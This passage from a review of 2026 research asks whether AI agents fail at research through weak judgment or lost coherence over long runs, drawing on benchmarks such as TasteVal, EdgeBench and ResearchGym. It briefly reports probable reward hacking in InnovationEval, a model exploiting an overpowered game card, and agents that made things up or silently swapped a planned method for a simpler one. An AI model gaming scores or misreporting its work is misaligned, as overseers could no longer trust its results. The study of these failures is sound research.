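IdeaTaste also separates judgment from task length less cleanly than TASTE does. Its agents had 20 steps to search, take notes and revise, so they had some chance to lose track of what they had read. The six models were mostly small or mid-sized, and none was among the strongest available.

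Expert preference might not be a better standard for proposals like these. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a model that writes proposals meant to resemble later work. Graduate students compared 60 of its proposals with ones drawn from published papers, and the model's proposals won 25, lost 25 and tied 10. The three judges of each pair were unanimous only 5% to 12% of the time, while judges choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would be unanimous 11% of the time.

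### From proposals to choices inside a project

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested choices closer to those an agent faces during a project. Eight models read a project's goal and its results so far, then chose between a next step the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders. They chose the authors' step both times for between 45% and 67.5% of the pairs, where random guessing would give 25%.

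Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose the authors' step 61% of the time. Giving the models half credit whenever their answer changed with the order puts them on roughly the same scale. The best model then scores about 75%, and the worst between 54% and 59%. These scores don't suggest that models are worse than people, although the people answered only 23 of the 80 pairs.

But a crude rule that always picks the step more similar to the project's description would match the authors' choice 80% of the time, so matching that choice is a weak test of judgment. Trehan and Chopra treat the authors' choice as a reference point rather than a correct answer.

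Running the experiments gives a firmer standard for judging ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses benchmark scores to decide which of two ideas was better, and Jaffe and Sherburn have models predict an experiment's score in a side test. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models fine-tuned on past outcomes get the best results on research ideas, much as in management.

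In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read recent papers and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time. The models ranked their proposals and gave each a probability of passing a threshold they had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The models' forecasts scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual pass rate.

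A fresh copy of each model, which read only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments. There was no measurable benefit from the agent's extra reading and searching, or harm from its longer session. In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment that model judges later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human baseline, so these results cannot show whether a researcher would have ranked the experiments better.

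Even a perfect test of proposals would leave out much of the judgment that a project requires. In such a test, the model is given the options and asked to choose. The persona agent in the shadow evaluations had no such prompt when it dropped two of its three methods. It also had to interpret its own weak results, whereas a proposal is judged before there are any. An agent could therefore do well on TASTE and still abandon a good idea after a bad experiment.

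Conversely, a model that is poor at picking problems may do well once someone gives it a problem and it can run a quick test instead of relying on its first impression. TASTE partly tests strategic taste, whereas most choices in the shadow evaluations were tactical.

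## How agents choose experiments when another model writes the code

Judging a proposal takes a few minutes, but a research project requires dozens of similar judgments, each of which depends on what the last experiment showed. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experimental judgment, TasteVal, keeps the long project but removes the coding. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model writes and runs the code. If agents do badly at research because bugs and debugging logs pile up over a long run, they should do better when another model handles the debugging.

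### The Researcher and the Coder

The model under test plays the Researcher, which reads the task and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher cannot see the code or run its own. The Coder may not suggest experiments, interpret results or fill in important details that the Researcher left out. Two more models enforce this division. One rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate the code, and the other rejects reports that contain research advice.

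The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modeling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models cannot learn them in advance, but they published one task they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, much of it spam and cookie notices, and must select the 500 million tokens that will best train a small model. In a sample exchange, the Researcher first asks for an unfiltered selection with an equal share for each language, as a baseline for later experiments.

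Each run has one H100 GPU and ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking between experiments doesn't count toward the 40 hours, because the GPU is idle. After each scored experiment, the Researcher learns its score on a validation set, a collection of examples for checking progress. The final result is the score on a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

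For comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford directed the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. Each model's score was the average of its six attempts at a task, so the comparison favors the experts.

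### The compute multiplier

A model's compute multiplier is the compute that the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the model needs. Suppose the expert finishes with some score after all 40 GPU hours, and the model first reaches that score after 20. The multiplier is then

40 / 20 = 2,

and the model counts as having twice the expert's experimental taste. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. An expert who passed that score after 10 hours would leave the model with a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25.

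*TastyBench* had already described taste as a multiplier on compute, because someone who wastes half of their experiments needs twice as much GPU time to learn the same things. In TasteVal, however, the Researcher runs one experiment at a time on one GPU, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time, not with half as many machines.

The multiplier can make small differences in the final score look large. Suppose the expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the rest. A model that ends at 90% of the expert's score has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% better score quadruples the multiplier. It therefore helps to also check the performance multiplier, which compares only the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

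A model that overtakes the expert gets credit for how early it does so, but not for how far ahead it finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with the best runs of Claude Opus 5.0, and the oldest models with GPT-4, then converting the results to the expert scale.

### Results against the experts

The strongest models did at least as well as the experts:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
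|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above the expert level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. So models have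 recently improved mostly by needing less compute to reach a good result, while their final results have improved much less.

The comparison may be a little unfair to the experts, who are used to writing their own code. They had 5.6 descriptions rejected per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the descriptions were too vague. The rejections used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so they probably explain little of the gap. The comparison favored the experts on spending, since an average run cost $9,123 with an expert, including salary, and $282 with Opus 5.5.

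The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is the most useful for diagnosing the failures in the shadow evaluations, because that model wrote both rejected papers. In TasteVal it finished about level with the best expert, in runs that were also long (a median of 48 hours across all models). If it were simply bad at long tasks, we would expect it to struggle here too. But TasteVal differs from the shadow evaluations in several ways besides the separate Coder. The Researcher has a score to improve, learns quickly whether an experiment worked, and may not stop until the budget has run out. That last rule prevents an agent from giving up early, as the persona agent did, so TasteVal cannot reveal that weakness.

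Cheating does not explain the good scores. A model audited every run for submissions that broke the rules, and people checked what it flagged. None of the final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra broke the rules. In InnovationEval, by contrast, probable reward hacking made the failures hard to interpret.

### One agent doing both jobs

To test whether the division of labor changed the results, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do everything itself, with the same budgets and six attempts at each of the eight tasks. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, which was not detectably different from the 0.84 it got with a separate Coder.

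The ratio between the two figures is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67. Handing over the code could therefore have made the model up to 67% more efficient or up to 31% less efficient, but the burden of coding is unlikely to have been halving its efficiency.

Two effects of dividing the work could also have canceled out. A Researcher with a Coder has fewer details to keep track of, but it knows less about what happened in each experiment. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system for developing recommendation models that divides the work partly to reduce this load. One agent follows the code and the training closely, and the other compares lines of research without keeping every training log in its conversation. TasteVal's Researchers should get the same benefit, but they may lose as much by not seeing the code. The Coder also used a lower reasoning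 setting than the agent that worked alone, which could have made the divided version perform worse.

The agent working alone ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score. Its runs cost $101 on average, compared with $190.

This comparison can reveal only a limited amount about failure because Opus 4.8 was already close to the experts, leaving no large deficit for poor judgment or poor coherence to explain. Repeating it with GPT-5, which performed at 0.12 times the expert level, would be more informative. If GPT-5 did far worse without the Coder, we would know that execution was causing some of its trouble. If it did equally badly with and without the Coder, its choices of experiment would be the more likely cause.

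### The Researcher's own long run

Even when another model writes the code, the Researcher still has a long task. It has to remember the results of perhaps two dozen experiments, stick to a plan and allocate the GPU budget sensibly. An agent with poor long-horizon coherence could fail at this.

Newer models keep improving for longer. After the first 30 GPU hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. This could be a gain in coherence, but a model can also stop improving because it has run out of ideas. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings, which a model with perfect memory but few ideas would also do. Jaffe and Sherburn do not give the same figure for the experts, so it is unclear whether 43% is low.

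Two of their preliminary experiments suggest that memory is not the main constraint. They limited every Researcher to a context window of 200,000 tokens because models that can handle far more, such as a million, did no better with the larger window. They also built a simpler scaffold for the oldest models, which leaves the model much less to manage by showing it the task and the experiment history on every turn and asking only for the next experiment. The older reasoning models o1 and o3 performed equally well with either scaffold. If managing the run had been their main difficulty, the simpler scaffold should have helped.

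The strongest evidence on this point comes from recalculating the results as if every run had ended sooner. The models' ranking after 5 GPU hours is almost the same as after 40, with a correlation of 0.94. From 10 hours onwards, Opus 5.5 stays between 2.0 and 2.4 times the expert level, and Fable 5.1 between 1.6 and 2.0. Neither model fell back relative to the experts over time, as it would have if it had lost coherence and they had not.

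That is reassuring only for projects of about this size. The agents in the shadow evaluations had six days, used hundreds of GPU hours, and also had to write and revise a paper. TasteVal's Researcher can also partly recover from forgetting, since it can reread reports of earlier experiments and see from its score history which ideas worked.

### Mistakes from the first experiment on

Some differences between models and experts appear too early in a run to be explained by its length. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run.

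If identical runs differ by half a point, an improvement of 0.3 points may be luck, and a Researcher that accepts it as real may build the next experiment on a change that does nothing. This is a mistake in interpreting results, much like the agents' trust in underpowered tests in the shadow evaluations, and an agent can make it without forgetting anything. The habit evidently did not stop Fable 5.1 from matching the experts, perhaps because the tasks have unusually reliable scores. It could do much more harm in a field where results are noisy.

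Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and canceled 5, while the model proposed 24 and canceled fewer than one on average, usually because of a bug. Testing ideas separately lets a researcher drop a bad one sooner, but bundling them requires fewer rounds of reporting, so the model's approach is not clearly worse.

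Neither the models nor the experts invented anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the existing literature and sort them by originality:

- *Tuned* submissions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine known parts in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed part.
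- *Invented* submissions contain at least one structural part that is new to the literature.

None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions was Invented either (20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified), so the absence of new methods is not evidence that agents are less creative than researchers. Forty GPU hours may be too few for invention to be worthwhile, or a good combination of known methods may be enough to do well on these tasks. Among the models, the runs with the lowest multipliers mostly ended in Tuned submissions, and the better runs mostly in Composed ones.

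In a side test, models predicted an experiment's validation score from its description and the earlier results in the same run. The test measured their errors relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in that run. Guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

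On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Experimental efficiency has been rising much faster, so the best Researchers may succeed largely by responding well to results rather than by predicting them. This is only a guess, because the test had no human comparison and experts may predict no better.

### What more thinking does

Opus 5.0 was a better Researcher at higher reasoning settings. Its compute multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a scaffold that made the model keep working while it waited for an experiment, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished.

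On the six tasks used for this comparison, the extra work made Opus 5.0 about 1.38 times as efficient as at its highest ordinary setting and cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra work might not have helped. The model's behavior did change. It commonly predicted numerical results and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely and canceled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25.

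These results are some evidence against the idea that agents get worse simply because they produce a lot of text. The extra thinking before a single result could fill the model's entire context window, which should cause more compaction and give the model more chances to forget. If that did any harm, the benefits of thinking outweighed it. On Taste-Bench, by contrast, more reasoning hardly improved the models' choices. One likely reason is that a TasteVal Researcher can use the time to study its results and look up papers, whereas a model answering a Taste-Bench question has only the log it was given.

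### Hiding the scoring rule

Research rarely comes with a reliable score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that a hidden score existed, but not how it was calculated, and gave it no validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its efficiency, with an interval from 19% to 104%. If the drop is real, project length cannot explain it, because the budgets stayed the same. But the experts never attempted the messy versions and might have lost just as much. The figures therefore show how much the models depend on clear feedback, but not whether they depend on it more than people do.

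In almost every messy run, the models built their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 seems to have shown better judgment about what to measure.

### Whether compute efficiency is taste

One can object that a benchmark with a clear score measures skill at optimization rather than taste. *TastyBench* defines taste as the judgment behind open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. In TasteVal's standard tasks, there usually is an obvious way, which is to run the experiment and look at the validation score. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, so a Researcher could do well by trying sensible things quickly, without a good sense of which ideas will matter in a year.

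Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They write that progress on their tasks has come from shallow and moderate optimization, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and might slow if it began to require new ideas. Their definition is defensible because most researchers' daily decisions are of this kind. Someone who consistently reaches the same result with half the experiments has better judgment about experiments, even if they choose problems poorly. In this narrower sense, the best models no longer lack taste, at least when someone else supplies the problem and the score.

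The gap between narrow and broad taste also appears in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues report that in the typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that fits recent estimates of AI's effect on progress, AI's research taste matches a median researcher's in September 2026. This figure is inferred from the overall pace of research and is well below 2.3 times the best of several experts.

Kanke separated judgment from coding in much shorter projects and let the agent choose the question. The agents proposed follow-up experiments to recent papers, and one of two strong models carried out each experiment in at most 45 minutes on a GPU. Two model judges first searched the literature to see whether each idea was new, and three separate model auditors later judged whether the finished experiments were sound and valuable. Of the 415 experiments, 194 met all three conditions. About three in five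 proposals from the four larger models met them, but only about one in five from the two smaller ones.

Poor coding cannot explain that gap, because the same two models carried out every agent's experiments. The experiments GPT-6 Luna described were technically sound as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% of Sol's.

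Even the larger models often proposed obvious experiments. Of all the proposals, 44% matched an experiment on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, every agent based on the four larger models wrote down the same check first. These agents had a whole paper to draw on and had not just worked through a long project, so loss of coherence over a long run is a poor explanation for their lack of variety.

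Kanke also compared single agents that did all this work in one continuous session with teams that divided it among fresh copies of the same model. The teams averaged 2.7 worthwhile experiments out of five and the single agents 2.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real difference would not clearly favor shorter sessions, because the teams also had a critic and two sets of drafts to choose from.

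## Whether choices get worse as a project goes on

In TasteVal, the best models kept their lead over the experts as the hours passed, but another model did their coding and debugging. An agent that works alone has much more to keep track of. If it chooses poorly because it loses coherence, its choices should start out good and get worse as time passes or its context fills up, and a fresh context or better notes should restore its judgment. Neither should help much if the agent lacks taste.

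Slower progress doesn't by itself show that an agent's choices are getting worse. Sensible researchers try their most promising ideas first, so their second week usually yields less than their first even if their judgment hasn't changed. A good test has to compare the agent's late choices with a baseline, such as the choices of a fresh agent that takes over the same work.

### Progress over long runs

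*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent has at least 12 hours for each task and can submit its work for feedback as it goes. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 39.0 out of 100 after 2 hours to 45.7 after 4, 49.8 after 8 and 51.3 after 12.

The average scores of all five models closely follow the same kind of curve:

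S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that score, and β sets how steeply it rises. The curve explains at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average over 12 hours. It fits nearly as well in runs of 72 hours, which two models did on 18 of the tasks.

The ByteDance team derives this shape from a simple model of discovery. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

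dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

The rate of progress is proportional to x, the fraction of the task solved, because solved parts help to solve others, and to 1 − x because less remains to be found. An agent whose judgment stayed the same throughout would therefore still slow down.

The fit doesn't prove that judgment stays the same, though. The curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, so an agent that made only bad choices after the sixth hour would show a flat line from then on. Averaging over many tasks would also hide breakdowns that happened at different times. The smooth curves count against a sudden collapse at some common hour, but a gradual decline in judgment could produce similar curves.

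In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) saw a plateau and took it as a sign of lost coherence. They chose five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed the method each paper had introduced, keeping the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. An agent running GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model usage to beat the older methods. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run its average score also beat the removed method's.

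Most of the agent's gains came early, and they stopped after about nine hours. From then on, it spent much of its effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider this consistent with an agent losing track of its work as its context fills up. They also resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10, and the results did not improve. This makes a shortage of time an unlikely explanation, but an agent that had run out of ideas would have stalled in the same way. Giving a fresh agent the code as it stood at nine hours would have helped show whether the original agent had lost track of its work or run out of ideas.

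The longest runs come from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), in which 18 models tried to improve an optimizer so that a small language model reached a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had eight GPUs and no internet access, and could claim a record only if eight training runs passed the quality threshold on average.

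| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's scaffold) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
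| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Opus 4.8, whose hypotheses grew narrower in the shadow evaluations, saved 110 steps here on the first day and another 162 over the next two. With a clear metric, it can evidently keep finding improvements for days.

The table shows only each model's best run. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 would have stalled. Luck also affects the results. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point.

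### Poor choices on the first day

The logs of these runs show many bad choices that came too early for lost coherence to explain. One ResearchGym task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method the agents proposed combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered for earlier categories. Each run began without the history of the others, but this did not make the methods more varied. The instructions encouraged the agents to search the literature, but the agents rarely found ideas that way and often seemed to take their approach from the code they were given.

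Garikaparthi and colleagues sorted the recurring failures in the logs into seven kinds. Only one, context-length limits, is directly about memory. As runs went on, the agents called tools incorrectly, made things up, and lost important facts when the scaffold summarized earlier work. Another kind, losing track of parallel experiments, may also be partly a memory problem.

The other five are closer to judgment:

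- The agents trusted weak hypotheses without basic checks.
- They adjusted settings when the results called for a larger change.
- They changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell what had worked.
- They kept patching the first approach that ran, which the researchers call impatience.
- They started expensive experiments before checking that the code was correct.

The list has no counts, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from context length and how much from impatience or overconfidence.

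Even a failure late in a run can have little to do with memory. One agent checked a training log at least six times, although the log had stopped changing about eight hours earlier. It noticed the frozen timestamp but guessed that the output was buffered and kept waiting, when in fact the training had crashed.

In another test, the agent received a short description of the idea behind the removed method, but it still failed to beat the older methods on any of the five tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held it back more than a lack of ideas. On one task, it restated the idea correctly and built a program to generate artificial training data, but the program never produced any. Runs with this hint did average 53% of the original papers' scores, compared with 39% without it. The hint may have helped, but scores varied so much between runs that it is hard to tell.

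In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) list lost context and weak taste as separate failures. They tried four times to have a chain of AI agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and older Claude models, produce a machine-learning paper. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper good enough for a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

The memory problems appeared mostly during coding and writing. The coding agent invented new settings instead of looking them up in the plan, and the writing agent relied on recent results and forgot the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments. Configuration files and session logs helped until there were so many files that they became hard to manage.

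The problems with taste often appeared earlier, in the hypotheses and plans. One plan used a fixed dataset for a method that has to keep collecting new data. Another set a search depth of 50,000, which made the experiment require far more computation without making it more informative.

Trehan and Chopra also describe a failure that is easy to mistake for poor taste. In one project, training was 1% complete when it ran into time limits. The agent then replaced the planned method, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard one. Someone who saw only the final code might think the agent had chosen a dull direction, when it had abandoned a more interesting one because it was hard to carry out. Trehan and Chopra observed the four attempts but ran no controlled comparisons, so they can't say how much each failure mattered or which of their remedies worked.

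*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) classifies failures on a much larger scale, using an AI judge to cover 800 runs on 100 tasks. The researchers checked the judge against human experts on 50 of the runs. The paper sorts the failures into 45 patterns and traces their cognitive causes to a shared weakness in metacognition. An agent that monitors its own thinking badly could both misjudge ideas and lose track of its work, so the two failures that Trehan and Chopra separate could have a common source. But labeling logs can't show that better self-monitoring would fix both.

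### Experimental habits in the optimizer runs

Prime Intellect found that almost every model in the optimizer runs came up with the same winning ideas, but they tested them differently. The weaker models made mistakes that an agent can make in its first hour. They threw away small gains that weren't big enough to set a record alone, rejected whole families of ideas after one training run, and treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

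The stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to old results. After adding an improvement, they checked whether the earlier ones still helped and removed those that didn't. They also retried ideas that had failed under an older recipe. Opus 5 set a new record by changing a setting it had already tuned. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that worsened results individually but improved them together.

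These habits require coherence, because an agent can't return to a failed idea that it has forgotten. They also require the judgment to see that a negative result applies only to the recipe that produced it. A long history seems to have helped these models by giving them more to reconsider.

This account comes mostly from reading logs, but one habit was easy to count. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent made its own measurement, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Better models may do more things well, so this doesn't prove that the measurement caused the success.

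### Scoring direction, execution and feedback separately

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, used formulas instead of someone's reading of the logs. They ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and calculated three scores from the results of each run:

| Score | What raises it | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | Finding a strong solution, and finding it early | 0.473–0.612 |
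| Execution | Making changes that run and give correct results | 0.880–0.967 |
| Feedback control | Keeping the best result and recovering from setbacks | 0.772–0.928 |

Execution was strong and similar across models, while the other two scores varied more. The scores aren't directly comparable, so this difference doesn't by itself show that agents are good engineers with poor judgment. Execution is close to its maximum of 1, so it has little room to vary. Solution framing depends on how hard the tasks are, and an idea counts towards it only once the agent has made it work. Solution framing and execution were both lowest on tasks involving low-level GPU code, perhaps because agents that struggled to write the code also took longer to reach a good result.

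Feedback control is more relevant to coherence. An agent that had lost track of its work would often finish with something worse than its best earlier version. Six of the seven models finished with at least 93% of their best score on average, and the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, finished with 80%. For some models, however, this is weak evidence of coherence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had few chances to lose track of its work, because it had only about 2.5 versions scored per run, and the first already had 84% of its eventual best score.

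### Erasing an agent's memory

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether long runs damage judgment. They stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it in two ways from the same code. One agent carried on as usual, while the other continued with its conversation, its notes and the comments in the code erased. They then compared the next version each agent produced.

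Across 32 tasks, six of the seven models did worse without their accumulated history, which suggests that the history did them more good than harm. The loss ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception, Kimi K2.7-Code, did better by 0.013 without its history, because a few of the agents that kept theirs submitted unfinished work and scored zero.

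On average, then, keeping the history helped the agent. But in some runs the agent carried forward a premature conclusion or kept refining a solution that could not get much better, much like the epistemic lock-in some coauthors saw in the shadow evaluations. Erasing the history removes such mistakes along with the useful facts. An agent with a clean context and a good summary of what it had learned might have beaten both versions, but this experiment did not test one. The midpoint also came at most about six hours into a run, before the ninth hour, when the ResearchGym agent stalled.

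*EdgeBench* includes a harsher version of the test. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, and only the best of the six counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best separate attempts averaged 36.1. The agent had to rebuild its code at the start of each new attempt, so some of the difference comes from lost work rather than lost knowledge.

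A third experiment changed how much the agent could keep in view. With a context window of a million tokens, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points more after 2 hours than with a window of 200,000, and 4.4 points more after 12. Compaction therefore seems to have cost it something, even though it could save notes to files. But if each compaction added to the damage, the gap should have grown during the run. It shrank slightly instead. (In TasteVal, larger windows made no difference.)

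### Learning from notes in a board game

If an agent chooses badly because it forgets, better notes should help. One test of this is Earthborne Rangers, the board game in which Opus 4.8 and two other models failed to improve even with their own notes. Epoch AI chose the game partly because models were unlikely to know it from training (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). A player can complete up to 21 objectives in the opening part of the game, and an expert completed 20.

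The agents knew that only the last fifth of the games would count, but they still explored very little. The best deck of cards might allow a score twice as high as the worst, but each model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games. They also played carelessly, losing an average of 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, the game's version of damage, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

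Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were at most part of the problem. A later guide with more explicit instructions helped more, but an agent that follows step-by-step instructions has fewer decisions to make.

Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it plays only two. In July 2026 the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. The best human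 player had used the same card.

Epoch attributes the improvement in learning to better notes. Writing good notes takes judgment about what to include as well as memory. An outside audit of the benchmark in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. So the improvement may come partly from models getting better at recognizing what matters.

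Results on context size were also mixed. Epoch compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's window. Compacting later lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and raised Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Opus 4.8 did 3.4 points worse with the fuller context, although in *EdgeBench* it had done better with a larger window. A full context seems to harm some models on some tasks, but there is no evidence here that it harms all of them.

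Li and colleagues had each model write a short list of lessons from a task it had finished, then use the list on new tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved most, by an average of 0.093. Its lessons were largely about checking requirements and undoing bad changes, and its share of runs that scored zero fell from 13 in 57 to none. Those are gains in carefulness more than in choice of direction. Opus 4.7's average score barely changed, and on one task the model spent six rounds on a trick from its notes that didn't suit the new problem.

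### Making agents stay with a question

If agents give up on good questions too soon, requiring them to continue should help even when their memory stays the same. Du and Chung (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* using Station, a simulated research community of six agents that run experiments, publish papers and read each other's work. The agents received the research question from a recent paper, without its findings. The researchers had divided those findings into about ten parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

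Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep the agents on course. A supervising agent approved each research proposal and made the agent that wrote it stick to it for a set period. Every 50 rounds, the agents also had to stop and consider whether human researchers would find their work important and whether they were about to give up too early.

When investigating whether a game-playing AI system makes internal plans, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. Without the two mechanisms, they rediscovered 57.9%, and the average project lasted 55.5 rounds instead of 67.0. The loss was largest for findings that required building on earlier ones. Both versions had the same memory aids, including a summary and a fresh context whenever an agent's conversation grew too long, so a difference in memory aids cannot explain the drop.

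Stronger commitment may explain this result, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together and ran each version only three times. GPT-5.5 also wrote the reflections for every agent, so the agents running on Claude and Gemini regularly received another model's assessment of their work. Station kept most of its advantage over other systems without the two mechanisms, since those systems rediscovered only 6% to 19% of the findings on this question. According to the research records, the other systems had chosen unsuitable things to measure early on, which held back their later work.

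Station's agents still often chose poor questions. An author of the original paper rated 24 of their proposals that did not overlap with its findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details. The sample was somewhat unfair to the agents, because it excluded every proposal that had led towards something the author already considered worth publishing. But these agents had summaries, fresh contexts, inherited notes and regular reminders to think about importance, so it is hard to blame all the weak proposals on forgetting.

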